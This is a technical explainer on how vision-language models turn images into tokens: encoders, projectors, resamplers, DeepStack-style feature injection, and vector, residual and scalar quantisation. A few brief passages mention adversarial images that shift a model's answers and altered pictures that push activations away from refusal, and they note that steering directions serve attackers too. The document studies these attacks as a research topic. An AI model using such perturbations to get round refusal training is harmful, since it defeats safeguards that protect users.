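# How vision-language models turn images into tokens, combine them with text, and fail on adversarial images

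## What happens inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the typical model into a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that reasons and writes, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

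When the language model starts processing, the image is a list of vectors next to the vectors for the words. An analyst can follow those vectors through the network and test which ones the answer depends on. An attacker can also change the vectors by altering the image's pixels, and a change too slight for a person to notice may shift them enough to change the answer. An image altered for this purpose is called an adversarial image.

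Training methods for these models have changed a good deal in a few years. But the language-model half is still a transformer, the architecture behind ordinary text models, as Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*. A small set of concepts therefore covers most of the field.

### Text as numbers, and a response as a product

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in that list. The numbering is arbitrary (tokens 4,012 and 4,013 need not be related), so the model first looks up each number in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, a vector whose values the model learned in training. *Language-Switching Triggers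 Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon, a text model built on the widely copied LLaMA design, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. With vectors of that length, a vocabulary of 32,000 entries would need a table of about 131 million numbers.

At the other end, the model gives a probability to every vocabulary entry as the next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, with one factor per token. If $I$ is the image, $P$ the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the response, then

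$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid I, P) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid I, P, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this formula for LLaVA, an early open model that many later experiments use. Suppose the photograph shows a dog on a red sofa, the question is "What colour is the sofa?" and the response is "The sofa is red". All four factors are conditioned on the image, but nearly all of the image's effect is probably on the last one, the probability of "red", because "The sofa is" would begin a good answer to that question for almost any photograph.

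The model predicts each new token from its own earlier output as well as from the image, and that output grows while the image stays the same size. In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens over a long description. For 500 photographs, they had GPT-4o sort words into those the picture supports and those the model invented, then tracked how highly the model ranked each kind as its description went on. Words for things in the picture fell in the ranking, and invented ones rose. They measured this drift directly, but their explanation, that accumulated text dilutes the visual information, is a hypothesis.

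Training uses the same product. Liu and colleagues adjusted LLaVA to make the correct answer tokens more probable, and computed the loss only on those tokens. This procedure does not directly require the vectors for an image to resemble the vectors for words, as long as they make the correct words more likely. This is one reason why special methods are needed to find out what the image vectors contain.

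### From pixels to patches

The usual visual encoder is a vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced for classifying images. It cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$ (a pixel count here, no longer the prompt), which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. An encoder common in open models takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, so it produces a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder lines these up in a row, multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. Patch size is expensive to reduce: halving the side quadruples the number of vectors.

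The 576 vectors then pass through the encoder's stack of transformer layers, which outputs 576 new vectors, one for each patch. In every layer, each patch can draw on all the others, so the vector for the arm of the sofa may well carry information about the dog too.

*Decoupling Vision and Language* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of models, in which a learned projection maps these continuous vectors directly into the language model's embedding space. In the other family, the model first replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a finite list of vectors, so that an index number identifies each piece of the image.

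The literature uses "visual token" for both continuous vectors and discrete codebook entries, which misleads people because a text token is an item from a finite list. Liu and colleagues call LLaVA's projected vectors "visual tokens" and compare training the projection to training a "visual tokenizer", but LLaVA never discretises anything, and its image vectors can take any value. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, use the term in the same way for 15 models. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) explicitly defines it to cover both cases. The model in *LongCat-Next* (2026), by contrast, does turn pictures into codebook indices and learns an embedding for each, much as a text model does for words. Saying that a model "tokenises images" therefore doesn't specify whether each piece of the picture has an index. Where the distinction matters, this report uses "projected token" for the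 continuous kind and "discrete visual token" for the kind with an index.

### The residual stream

Image vectors and text embeddings have the same width, so the model can put them in a single sequence. For the sofa question, that sequence might contain 576 vectors for the photograph followed by about seven for the question. The language model then applies the same operations to every position, whether it holds an image vector or a text embedding.

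Each position keeps one running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream, and the name stuck. A layer never overwrites the stream. It reads the current vector, computes something and adds the result. With $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ in layer $l$, the rule is

$$x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{l} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

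where $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention block adds and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward block adds. The two work in turn. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out that the feed-forward block reads the stream after attention has written to it, so it can process in the same layer whatever attention has just brought in. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block, as most analyses do.)

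Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Information that enters the stream stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

### Attention, the only way across

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention, by contrast, combines information from different positions.

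From its current vector, every position computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. To update position $i$, the model takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of each position that $i$ may read, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key. It then passes these scores through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies by one more matrix and adds the result to position $i$. A layer runs many such units, or heads, side by side and sums their outputs:

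$$a_i^{l} = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on position $j$ when it updates position $i$, and the two $W$ matrices produce the value and map it back to the width of the stream.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) stress in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that only attention heads move information between positions. The photograph occupies its own positions and the word "red" comes from a different one, so the colour of the sofa can reach the answer only if a head in some layer carries it there. If every attention weight from the text to the image were zero, the content of the picture could not affect any word. An experimenter can set these weights to zero in chosen layers and for chosen positions, and see what the model can no longer do.

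The condition $j \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *What's in the Image?* (2024) points out that in models that place the picture first, the question and answer positions can attend to the image positions, but not the reverse. The vectors at the image positions are therefore the same whether the user asks about the sofa or the dog, and the model can select what is relevant to the question only at the text positions that follow. The order is a design choice, however. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA, they randomly placed the image before or after the first question, and image positions that come after the question can attend to it.

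The mask also allows two kinds of path from the image to the answer. The last position can attend to the image positions directly, or the question positions can attend to the image first and the last position can then attend to the question positions. Both are possible in every model of this type, and we can only find out by experiment which one a given model relies on.

The learned attention weights need not be finely tuned to the picture. When Xi and colleagues replaced part of them with preset values such as random noise, performance was comparable or better on a majority of their datasets. This is consistent with the point about positions, since even a random average over the image carries some information from it. It is also a good reason to distrust a map of attention weights as an account of what the model used.

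### From the last vector to a word

After the final layer, the model takes the vector at the last position, the only one with access to the whole input, and multiplies it by the output vocabulary matrix (or unembedding matrix). This matrix has one column per vocabulary entry, so the product has one score per entry. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Ferrando and colleagues note that because the final vector is a sum, the score for "red" is also a sum, to which each head and each feed-forward block contributes a separate term (again leaving the rescaling aside).

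The same multiplication can be done at all other positions and in all earlier layers. Those scores aren't used to generate text, but they are the basis of the logit lens, a common way of reading intermediate vectors as words.

### Activations and directions

An activation is any intermediate value that the network computes for a particular input, and the activations that matter most here are the vectors in the residual stream. Their individual entries are seldom worth examining, because no single entry has a privileged meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated the whole stream, and rotated the matrices that read and write it to match, the model would behave identically. A direction, which is a particular combination of entries, can carry meaning. Researchers usually find one by running the model on two inputs that differ in the respect of interest and taking the difference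 between the activations.

Li and colleagues computed such a direction for the presence of an image. They ran the same prompt with and without the visual tokens, recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer, and subtracted one recording from the other. While the model wrote its description, they added a small multiple of the difference to the stream (0.17 times, for LLaVA-1.5) and rescaled the result to the stream's original length. Together with a second technique that uses scores from late layers, this cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 46.4% to 20.4% when the model always chose the most probable token. The combined figure doesn't separate the direction's effect from that of the second technique. The result does show that a direction can be used to steer a model as well as to describe its internal state, and steering is useful to an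 attacker too.

### The order of work

The first step in studying a particular vision-language model is to find out whether its visual tokens are projected or discrete, because nearly every later method depends on this. If they are discrete, the image tokeniser needs separate study to establish how it picks codebook entries and what information it discards in doing so. The next step is to determine the exact layout of the sequence, since tracing an image's influence requires knowing which positions it occupies.

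An analyst first reads the visual tokens layer by layer. This takes little work and suggests where to look, but a vector may contain plenty of information that the model never uses, so the analyst must then block or swap activations to see whether the answer changes. The last step is to test adversarial images. The analyst can then check whether an altered picture changed the tokens or the answer and, if the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, whether the picture pushed its activations away from refusal.

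## Finding out how a given model takes in images

Two models can give the same answer about the same photograph and still take the picture in quite differently. For an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained weights), an analyst can find the design in the technical report, the code and the configuration file that accompanies the weights. The questions to ask are:

- Which vision encoder does the model use, if any, and from which encoder layer does it take the features?
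- Does it replace those features with codebook entries?
- What connects the encoder to the language model, and how many visual tokens come out?
- Do image features enter only at the language model's input, or at later layers too?
- Can the model generate images?
- Did the developer start from a text-only language model?

Several of these can be found quickly in a model's configuration file. Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the successor to LLaVA, lists a CLIP encoder with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, images of 336 pixels a side, patches of 14 pixels a side, and features taken from the second-to-last encoder layer. CLIP is a family of encoders that OpenAI trained to match images with captions; SigLIP, which many newer models use, is Google's counterpart. LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model is Vicuna-7B v1.5, a chat model derived from LLaMA 2. A second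 LLaVA configuration on Hugging Face, for a wider language model, also has fields for the projector type, which is a two-layer network, and for a resampler, which is set to null.

The encoder layer is easy to overlook. Anyone who analyses CLIP's final output is looking at vectors that LLaVA-1.5 never uses.

### The projected route in LLaVA-1.5

On the projected route, a small network called the projector maps each encoder vector into the language model's embedding space. With $v_i$ for the encoder's vector at patch $i$ and $p_i$ for the projected token,

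$$p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i), \qquad v_i \in \mathbb{R}^{d_v},\quad p_i \in \mathbb{R}^{d},$$

where $d_v$ is the encoder's width and $d$ the language model's. The projector handles each patch separately, so token $i$ still belongs to patch $i$, although $v_i$ already carries some information from the rest of the picture. Papers also call this part an adapter, a connector or a merger.

In the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues used a single learned matrix, so $p_i = W v_i$. For LLaVA-1.5 they switched to a two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), as Liu, Li and colleagues explain in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It has the form

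$$p_i = W_2\, g(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $g$ is a smooth nonlinear function, GELU, that acts on each entry. Without $g$ the two matrices would multiply out to one, and the second layer would add nothing.

LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the 336-pixel encoder already described, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports that it outputs the same 24 × 24 grid of 576 vectors. CLIP also produces one summary vector for the whole image, which LLaVA leaves out; code that counts 577 vectors is usually still including it. *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) confirms that the vectors have 1,024 numbers each in this encoder and 4,096 in Vicuna-7B. The projector therefore turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 4,096. If its hidden layer also has 4,096 entries, its two matrices hold 1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096, or about 21 million weights, roughly 0.3% of the language model's seven billion.

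The width of the tokens depends only on the language model. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model uses longer vectors, so the same 576 × 1,024 features become 576 × 5,120.

Such arithmetic is worth checking by running the code. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library expands the prompt with one image placeholder for every visual token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the placeholder has index 32,000, so an analyst can count how often that index occurs.

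### Why a projected token need not match any word

A text embedding is always a row of the embedding matrix, which has 32,064 rows in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A projected image token can be any vector the projector can output. If the projector is a single matrix from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, its possible outputs form a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. With an MLP, they form a curved surface of at most that many dimensions. Nothing in training places the word embeddings on that surface, so an exact match between a projected token and a word embedding would be a coincidence.

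The language model doesn't need visual tokens to match words either, because training rewards only the correct answer tokens. One patch may also have to convey a colour, a texture and part of a neighbouring object, and often no single word covers all three. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which visual tokens occupied their own space and did not correspond directly to language tokens.

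Developers usually begin by freezing the encoder and the language model and training only the projector. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter projector to connect Kimi K2.6's vision encoder to GLM 5.2 and 5.3, two very large, frozen language models without vision. A frozen language model can't adapt to images, so the projector has to produce vectors the model can already use. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues first trained the projector on 558,000 image-text pairs, then tuned the language model as well on 665,000 examples, so it could learn to use the projector's output.

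### Other connectors

The choice between a matrix and an MLP seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with an MLP and changed nothing else, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 46.8% to 47.3%, and the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 26.3 to 27.8. Some later developers kept the matrix. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a linear adapter after the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a linear projection in Google's Gemma 3.

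Models differ more in how many tokens they keep. Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, computes 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256, so each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. InternVL3.5 starts with an image of 448 by 448 pixels and merges each 2 by 2 block of vectors, also ending with 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT instead encodes up to five views of an image separately and keeps as many as 2,880 tokens. An analyst needs to know which method a model uses to map results back onto the image.

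A resampler breaks the link between token and place altogether. It has a fixed number of learned queries, and each query attends to all the encoder's vectors. In its simplest form, the output for query $m$ is

$$p_m = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_{mi}\, v_i W_V,$$

where the weights $\beta_{mi}$ come from comparing the query with each patch. The number of tokens stays the same however large the image is, and token 7 may draw on any part of it. The best-known resampler is the Q-Former, which the models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use. With the encoder and language model frozen, as *MS-Resampler* (2026) points out, the connector alone determines what visual information gets through, and in how many tokens. Liu and colleagues contrast the 129 million image-text pairs behind InstructBLIP's resampler with the 558,000 they needed. LLaVA-1.5 also scores higher on most shared benchmarks, but the two models'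 training data differ so much that the connector can't take all the credit.

With cross-attention, image vectors don't join the text sequence. Flamingo, an early model from DeepMind, has extra attention layers in which text positions supply the queries and image features supply the keys and values. T5Gemma 2, a recent model with a related design, has an encoder and a decoder. Its visual tokens enter the encoder, and each decoder block computes its own keys and values from the encoder's final output. The decoder therefore has no image positions whose residual stream an analyst could follow.

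### Features that enter at several layers

Some models add more image features after the language model has started processing. *DeepStack* (2024) introduced this design. Its input receives 576 tokens from a 336-pixel view of the image, and each of the first four layers receives another 576 from a 672-pixel version of the same image.

Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, uses the idea differently. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP-2 encoder and an MLP that turns each block of 2 × 2 features into one visual token. The model also takes features from three levels inside the encoder, maps each set with its own MLP, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. In the notation of the residual stream, the extra step at image position $i$ is

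$$x_i^{l} \leftarrow x_i^{l} + m_l\big(v^{(k_l)}\big)_i, \qquad l = 1, 2, 3,$$

where $k_l$ is the encoder level that feeds language-model layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the MLP for it. The additions land on existing positions, so the sequence gets no longer.

The architecture alone doesn't show which entry point the answer depends on. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* by giving the input and the later layers different versions of the same photograph. They recoloured one object from red to blue, in 128 edits across 64 photographs, and asked the model what colour it was. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the later layers received the blue object, and 5% changed when only the input did. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, no answers changed when only the later layers received the blue object, and 65–74% changed when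 only the input did.

The later features in Qwen3-VL can influence its answers. Du and colleagues also gave the later layers of the 32B model a stripe pattern that conflicted with the input image. The answers followed the later features 20% of the time when the input image was clean and 81% of the time when it was mildly blurred. Every answer stayed correct when there was no conflict, so an accuracy test would have missed this. A component that looks unimportant on clean photographs may matter a good deal on altered ones.

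You can't reliably tell how a model takes in images from its name. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes a modified LLaVA-1.5-7B that takes features from every fourth layer of its CLIP encoder. The standard version uses the same encoder but takes features from only one layer.

### Models with no vision encoder

A model may also have no image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and multiplies the 6,912 colour values of each patch by a single matrix. This step has 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder of 550 million. The model then adds a vector for the patch's coordinates and normalises the result. The tokens are still projected tokens because they are continuous and have the language model's width, but at the input each one holds information only from its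 own patch.

In an encoder-free model, the language model has to do the vision encoder's work itself. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the early-to-middle layers of Gemma 4 12B behave like an implicit encoder. The input tokens also keep more of the image than an encoder's tokens do. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) measured this by training decoders to rebuild scenes from visual tokens. On its score for recovered image structure, the encoder-free models Gemma 4 and Fuyu reached 0.31 and 0.65, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL, which have encoders, reached 0.02 and about 0.1. Shuffled tokens from the encoder-free models scored near zero.

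Leaving out the encoder probably lowers accuracy somewhat. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared an encoder-free model with one whose encoder was trained from scratch. The encoder-free model did worse on most visual benchmarks, though the two had the same loss on held-out text.

### Real models, sorted

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares six models that cover most of the designs, and *UniToken* (Jiao, Qiu and colleagues) adds one that combines both kinds of token. Chameleon and Emu3 use a VQ-GAN, an image tokeniser trained to rebuild the picture from its codes, so the codes mainly capture low-level detail. VILA-U also uses a codebook, but it quantises features that CLIP has already aligned with language.

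| Design | Models | What the language model receives | Text-only starting point | Generates images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected tokens | LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral | Continuous encoder features through a projector | Qwen2-7B; Mistral Nemo 12B | No |
| Projected tokens at several layers | Qwen3-VL | The same, plus features added at three layers | Qwen3 | No |
| Projected tokens without an encoder | Gemma 4 12B | Raw patches through one matrix | None | No |
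| Low-level discrete codes | Chameleon, Emu3 | Codebook entries from a VQ-GAN | None | Yes |
| Quantised semantic features | VILA-U | Codebook entries for CLIP-based features | LLaMA-2-7B | Yes |
| Separate paths | Janus | Projected SigLIP features for reading images, discrete tokens for producing them | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | Yes |
| Both kinds at once | UniToken | Discrete tokens followed by projected tokens | None (built on Chameleon) | Yes |

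Janus is easy to misclassify because it has a codebook and can generate images, but it uses projected tokens when it answers questions about a photograph. An analyst studying its answers should therefore treat it as a projected-token model. Emu3's developers released one version for generating images and another for answering questions. Serra and colleagues had to fine-tune the generation version before it could do both.

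The word "native" also needs checking, because sources use it differently. Google DeepMind calls all of Gemma 4 "natively multimodal". Serra and colleagues reserve the term for models that were trained from scratch on both images and text and can generate both. Only two of their six models, Chameleon and Emu3, meet that definition.

UniToken allows a fairly direct comparison of discrete tokens alone with discrete tokens plus continuous features. For each image, the model receives Chameleon's discrete tokens, a separator, and then SigLIP features that have passed through a two-layer MLP. Jiao and colleagues trained it and a discrete-only Chameleon on the same data. After training on 10 million image-understanding examples, UniToken averaged 53.2 on general visual benchmarks and 50.1 on benchmarks that involve reading text, compared with 45.4 and 28.7 for the discrete-only model. Adding 10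 million image-generation examples barely changed either model's understanding scores. On GenEval, a test of image generation, the discrete-only model scored 51.2 after training on generation alone but 31.1 after training on both tasks, while UniToken's score fell by less than two points.

Jiao and colleagues attribute the weaker understanding to information lost in quantisation. They may be right, but UniToken also gains an encoder that was already good at relating pictures to language, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

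### What current models do

Most of the recent open-weight models with published details project continuous image features into the language model. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think does this, as do four of the five Gemma 4 sizes, which use a frozen vision encoder. Those Gemma models can be set to a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens per image, so reported results should include the setting. Du and colleagues describe two more models from this year, Granite Vision 4.1 and Cosmos3, both with features at several layers. LongCat-Next is the exception, since it uses codebook indices. This covers only a handful of models, and some strong open-weight language models, including GLM 5.3, have no built-in vision.

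Most of these questions remain unanswered for closed models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights or configuration files of their flagship models, and they generally don't say which encoder, connector or codebook those models use, if any. A leaderboard that Google DeepMind reproduces lists an architecture type and a parameter count for the open models, but has dashes for both in the entry for Claude Fable 5, the top closed model. Outsiders also can't read or alter a closed model's activations, so they mostly have to guess whether findings from open models apply to it.

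## Turning encoder embeddings into discrete tokens

Replacing the encoder's vectors with codebook entries discards some of their information. Developers accept this loss mainly so that a language model can generate images the way it generates text, by choosing each piece from a fixed list. Generating continuous features requires a different training objective, such as regression or diffusion (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Vision as a Dialect*, 2025). Discrete tokens can also make training faster. In *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context* (2026), Peng, Meng and colleagues cut the time for a training step from 35.4 to 24.5 seconds by computing the tokens in advance and storing them as packed bits.

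### Choosing the nearest code

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced the usual method, vector quantisation, in a model named VQ-VAE. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, with one vector $h$ at each position.
2. A quantiser measures the distance from $h$ to every codebook entry $e_1, \dots, e_K$ and picks the nearest.
3. The index of that entry is the token for the position.
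4. A decoder looks up the chosen entries and rebuilds the image from them.

The second step is

$$k = \arg\min_{j \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \lVert h - e_j \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the codebook's three entries are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distance from $h$ = (0.48, 0.10) to the first entry is 0.48² + 0.10² = 0.2404, so the distance is about 0.490. The table gives the other distances, and those for a second vector with a slightly larger first number.

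| $h$ | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0, 1) | Chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.48, 0.10) | 0.490 | 0.530 | 1.020 | (0, 0) |
| (0.52, 0.10) | 0.530 | 0.490 | 1.039 | (1, 0) |

The two vectors are 0.04 apart, but their codes are 1 apart, because the boundary between those codes is at 0.5 on the first coordinate. By contrast, $h$ could move from (0.05, 0.10) to (0.48, 0.10), more than ten times as far, without changing its token. Quantisation therefore removes most small differences between images and magnifies a few. Experiments are needed to measure how often a slight change to a real image pushes vectors across a boundary.

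### Training through a choice

The VQ-VAE loss has three terms. With $x$ for the image, $\hat{x}$ for the rebuilt image and $e_k$ for the chosen code, it is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[h] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert h - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2 .$$

(The original uses a log-likelihood instead of the squared pixel error, but the two are equivalent for a suitable choice of distribution.) The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant.

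- The reconstruction term trains the encoder and decoder to preserve the image.
- The codebook term moves the chosen code towards $h$.
- The commitment term moves $h$ towards the chosen code. Without it, the encoder's vectors could grow or drift faster than the codes can follow, and keep switching from one code to another.

In the example, $h$ = (0.48, 0.10) and $e_k$ = (0, 0), so both squared distances are 0.2404. With a learning rate of 0.1, the codebook term moves the code to (0.096, 0.020). With $\beta$ at 0.25, a common setting, the commitment term moves $h$ only to (0.456, 0.095).

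The reconstruction term runs into a difficulty. A small movement of $h$ usually leaves the chosen code exactly where it was, so the derivative of $e_k$ with respect to $h$ is zero almost everywhere, and at a boundary it doesn't exist. Ordinary backpropagation would therefore give the encoder no information about how to improve the picture. VQ-VAE gets round this with the straight-through estimator: training copies the gradient from the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* puts it, as if the quantiser had done nothing. Keras' *Vector-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* does this in one line of code, which amounts to

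$$z = h + \mathrm{sg}[e_k - h].$$

The value of $z$ is $e_k$, so the decoder receives the code. But the bracket counts as a constant, so the derivative of $z$ with respect to $h$ is 1. The reconstruction term therefore never updates the codes, which is why *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* adds a separate term to train them.

The copied gradient is an approximation. Suppose the picture would improve if the first number in the decoder's input were slightly larger. Training then moves $h$ from, say, (0.48, 0.10) to (0.52, 0.10). The decoder's input jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 0) instead of increasing slightly, and the picture may get better or worse. The method still works well enough that nearly all the tokenisers below use it or something close to it.

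### How much the tokens can hold

A choice among $K$ codes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so $N$ positions carry at most

$$B = N \log_2 K .$$

A grid of 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codes, can hold at most 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, or 1,664 bytes. An uncompressed colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits, over 470 times as many. In practice, the tokens carry less information than this maximum because some codes are more common than others and neighbouring patches tend to be similar.

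A larger codebook adds little capacity. Doubling it to 16,384 codes adds one bit per position, for a total of 14,336 bits. Doubling the number of positions doubles the capacity, but it also gives the language model twice as many image tokens to process. Developers who want much more capacity without longer sequences therefore have to change how the quantiser builds its codes.

### Codebook size and unused codes

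In *VQRAE*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) quantised the features of a pretrained encoder using codebooks of different sizes. They scored the rebuilt images by rFID, which compares the feature statistics of rebuilt and original images (lower is better). Increasing the codebook from 4,096 to 16,384 entries cut rFID from 7.07 to 2.65. At 32,768 entries, rFID rose slightly to 2.78, and 4% of the entries went unused. They put this down to slow convergence.

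The length of each entry mattered just as much. With 16,384 entries, training didn't converge when entries had 256 numbers or fewer. At 384 numbers, the tokeniser used 64% of its entries and rFID was 7.69. At 1,536 numbers, it used all of them and rFID was 2.65. By contrast, earlier tokenisers with convolutional encoders generally used between 8 and 256 numbers per entry, and their codebooks tended to collapse when developers made the entries longer.

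Unused codes are an old problem with vector quantisation. The codebook term moves only the entries that the quantiser picks, so an entry that starts far from all the encoder's vectors is never picked and never moves. But the lost capacity can be small. In the case with 64% usage, about 10,500 entries remained, enough for 13.4 bits per position instead of 14. That codebook still rebuilt images worse than a fully used one with 4,096 longer entries. It probably fitted the features badly, which left entries unused and also caused most of the loss in image quality.

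One remedy is to train more than the selected codebook entry. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes IBQ, which makes large codebooks trainable by sending gradients to every entry at each step. VQRAE multiplies its whole codebook by one learned matrix, so any update to the matrix moves all the entries together.

### Several codes for one position

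A tokeniser can also give each position more than one code. VILA-U, a model from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VILA-U*, uses residual quantisation, in which each new code approximates the error left by the codes before it. Starting from $r_0 = h$, the quantiser repeats

$$k_d = \arg\min_{j} \lVert r_{d-1} - e_j \rVert^2, \qquad r_d = r_{d-1} - e_{k_d},$$

and the final approximation is the sum of the chosen codes. With the three codes from the earlier example and $h$ = (0.9, 0.8), the nearest code is (1, 0), which leaves a residual of (−0.1, 0.8). The nearest code to that residual is (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), and the error has shrunk from 0.81 to 0.22.

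VILA-U has a codebook of 16,384 codes. It represents a 256 by 256 pixel image with four codes at each of 256 positions, and a 384 by 384 pixel image with 16 codes at each of 729 positions. By the capacity formula, these hold 14,336 and 163,296 bits. The language model receives one combined vector per position, so the extra codes don't lengthen its input.

UniTok, another tokeniser for both understanding and generation, cuts each vector into pieces and quantises each piece with its own codebook. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each added codebook. Four codebooks of 4,096 entries each, for instance, would store only 16,384 entries but allow 2⁴⁸ combinations. However, the codebooks may learn much the same thing, so *PrimiTok* (2026) adds a training penalty to limit this redundancy.

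*DualToken* (2025) includes a rare comparison of quantisers with the same encoder and decoder settings. Replacing residual quantisation with UniTok's method cut rFID from 0.39 to 0.25 and raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 82.2%. Zero-shot accuracy measures how well the features match the names of object classes without training on those classes. The choice of quantiser can therefore affect how well tokens preserve both detail and meaning, although this test didn't involve a language model answering questions.

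### Rounding instead of looking up

Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) reduces the vector to a few numbers and rounds each to one of a fixed set of levels, so it needs no learned codebook. If number $i$ has $L_i$ levels, the number of possible codes is the product of all the $L_i$. *ARM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 numbers with two levels each, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 codes. That is small enough for an ordinary vocabulary, and the ARM model predicts visual tokens with one additional output layer.

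FSQ has no codebook entries that training can fail to update, but some codes may still go unused because no image produces that combination of levels. In ARM's best configuration, the tokeniser used 75.6% of its codes.

Binary spherical quantisation (BSQ) scales a vector to a fixed length and keeps only the sign of each number. Peng and colleagues' UniAR model keeps 64 signs per vector, so each code has 64 bits. That allows 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, codes, too many for an ordinary vocabulary. If each code had its own embedding of 4,096 numbers, the table would contain over 7 × 10²² numbers, and the output layer would have to score every code for each prediction. Almost none of the codes would occur in training, so the model couldn't learn anything about most of them individually.

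Peng and colleagues avoid both tables. For input, a small network computes a vector from the bits. For output, the model gives each bit two scores, one for 0 and one for 1. UniAR quantises features from four encoder layers into 64-bit codes and predicts a block of 2 × 2 positions at once, so it needs 2 × 64 × 4 × 4 = 2,048 scores per step. An image of 512 by 512 pixels then takes 256 steps and has a capacity of 262,144 bits, almost 20 times the 13,312 bits calculated earlier. *UniWeTok* (2026) uses longer codes, of 128 bits each.

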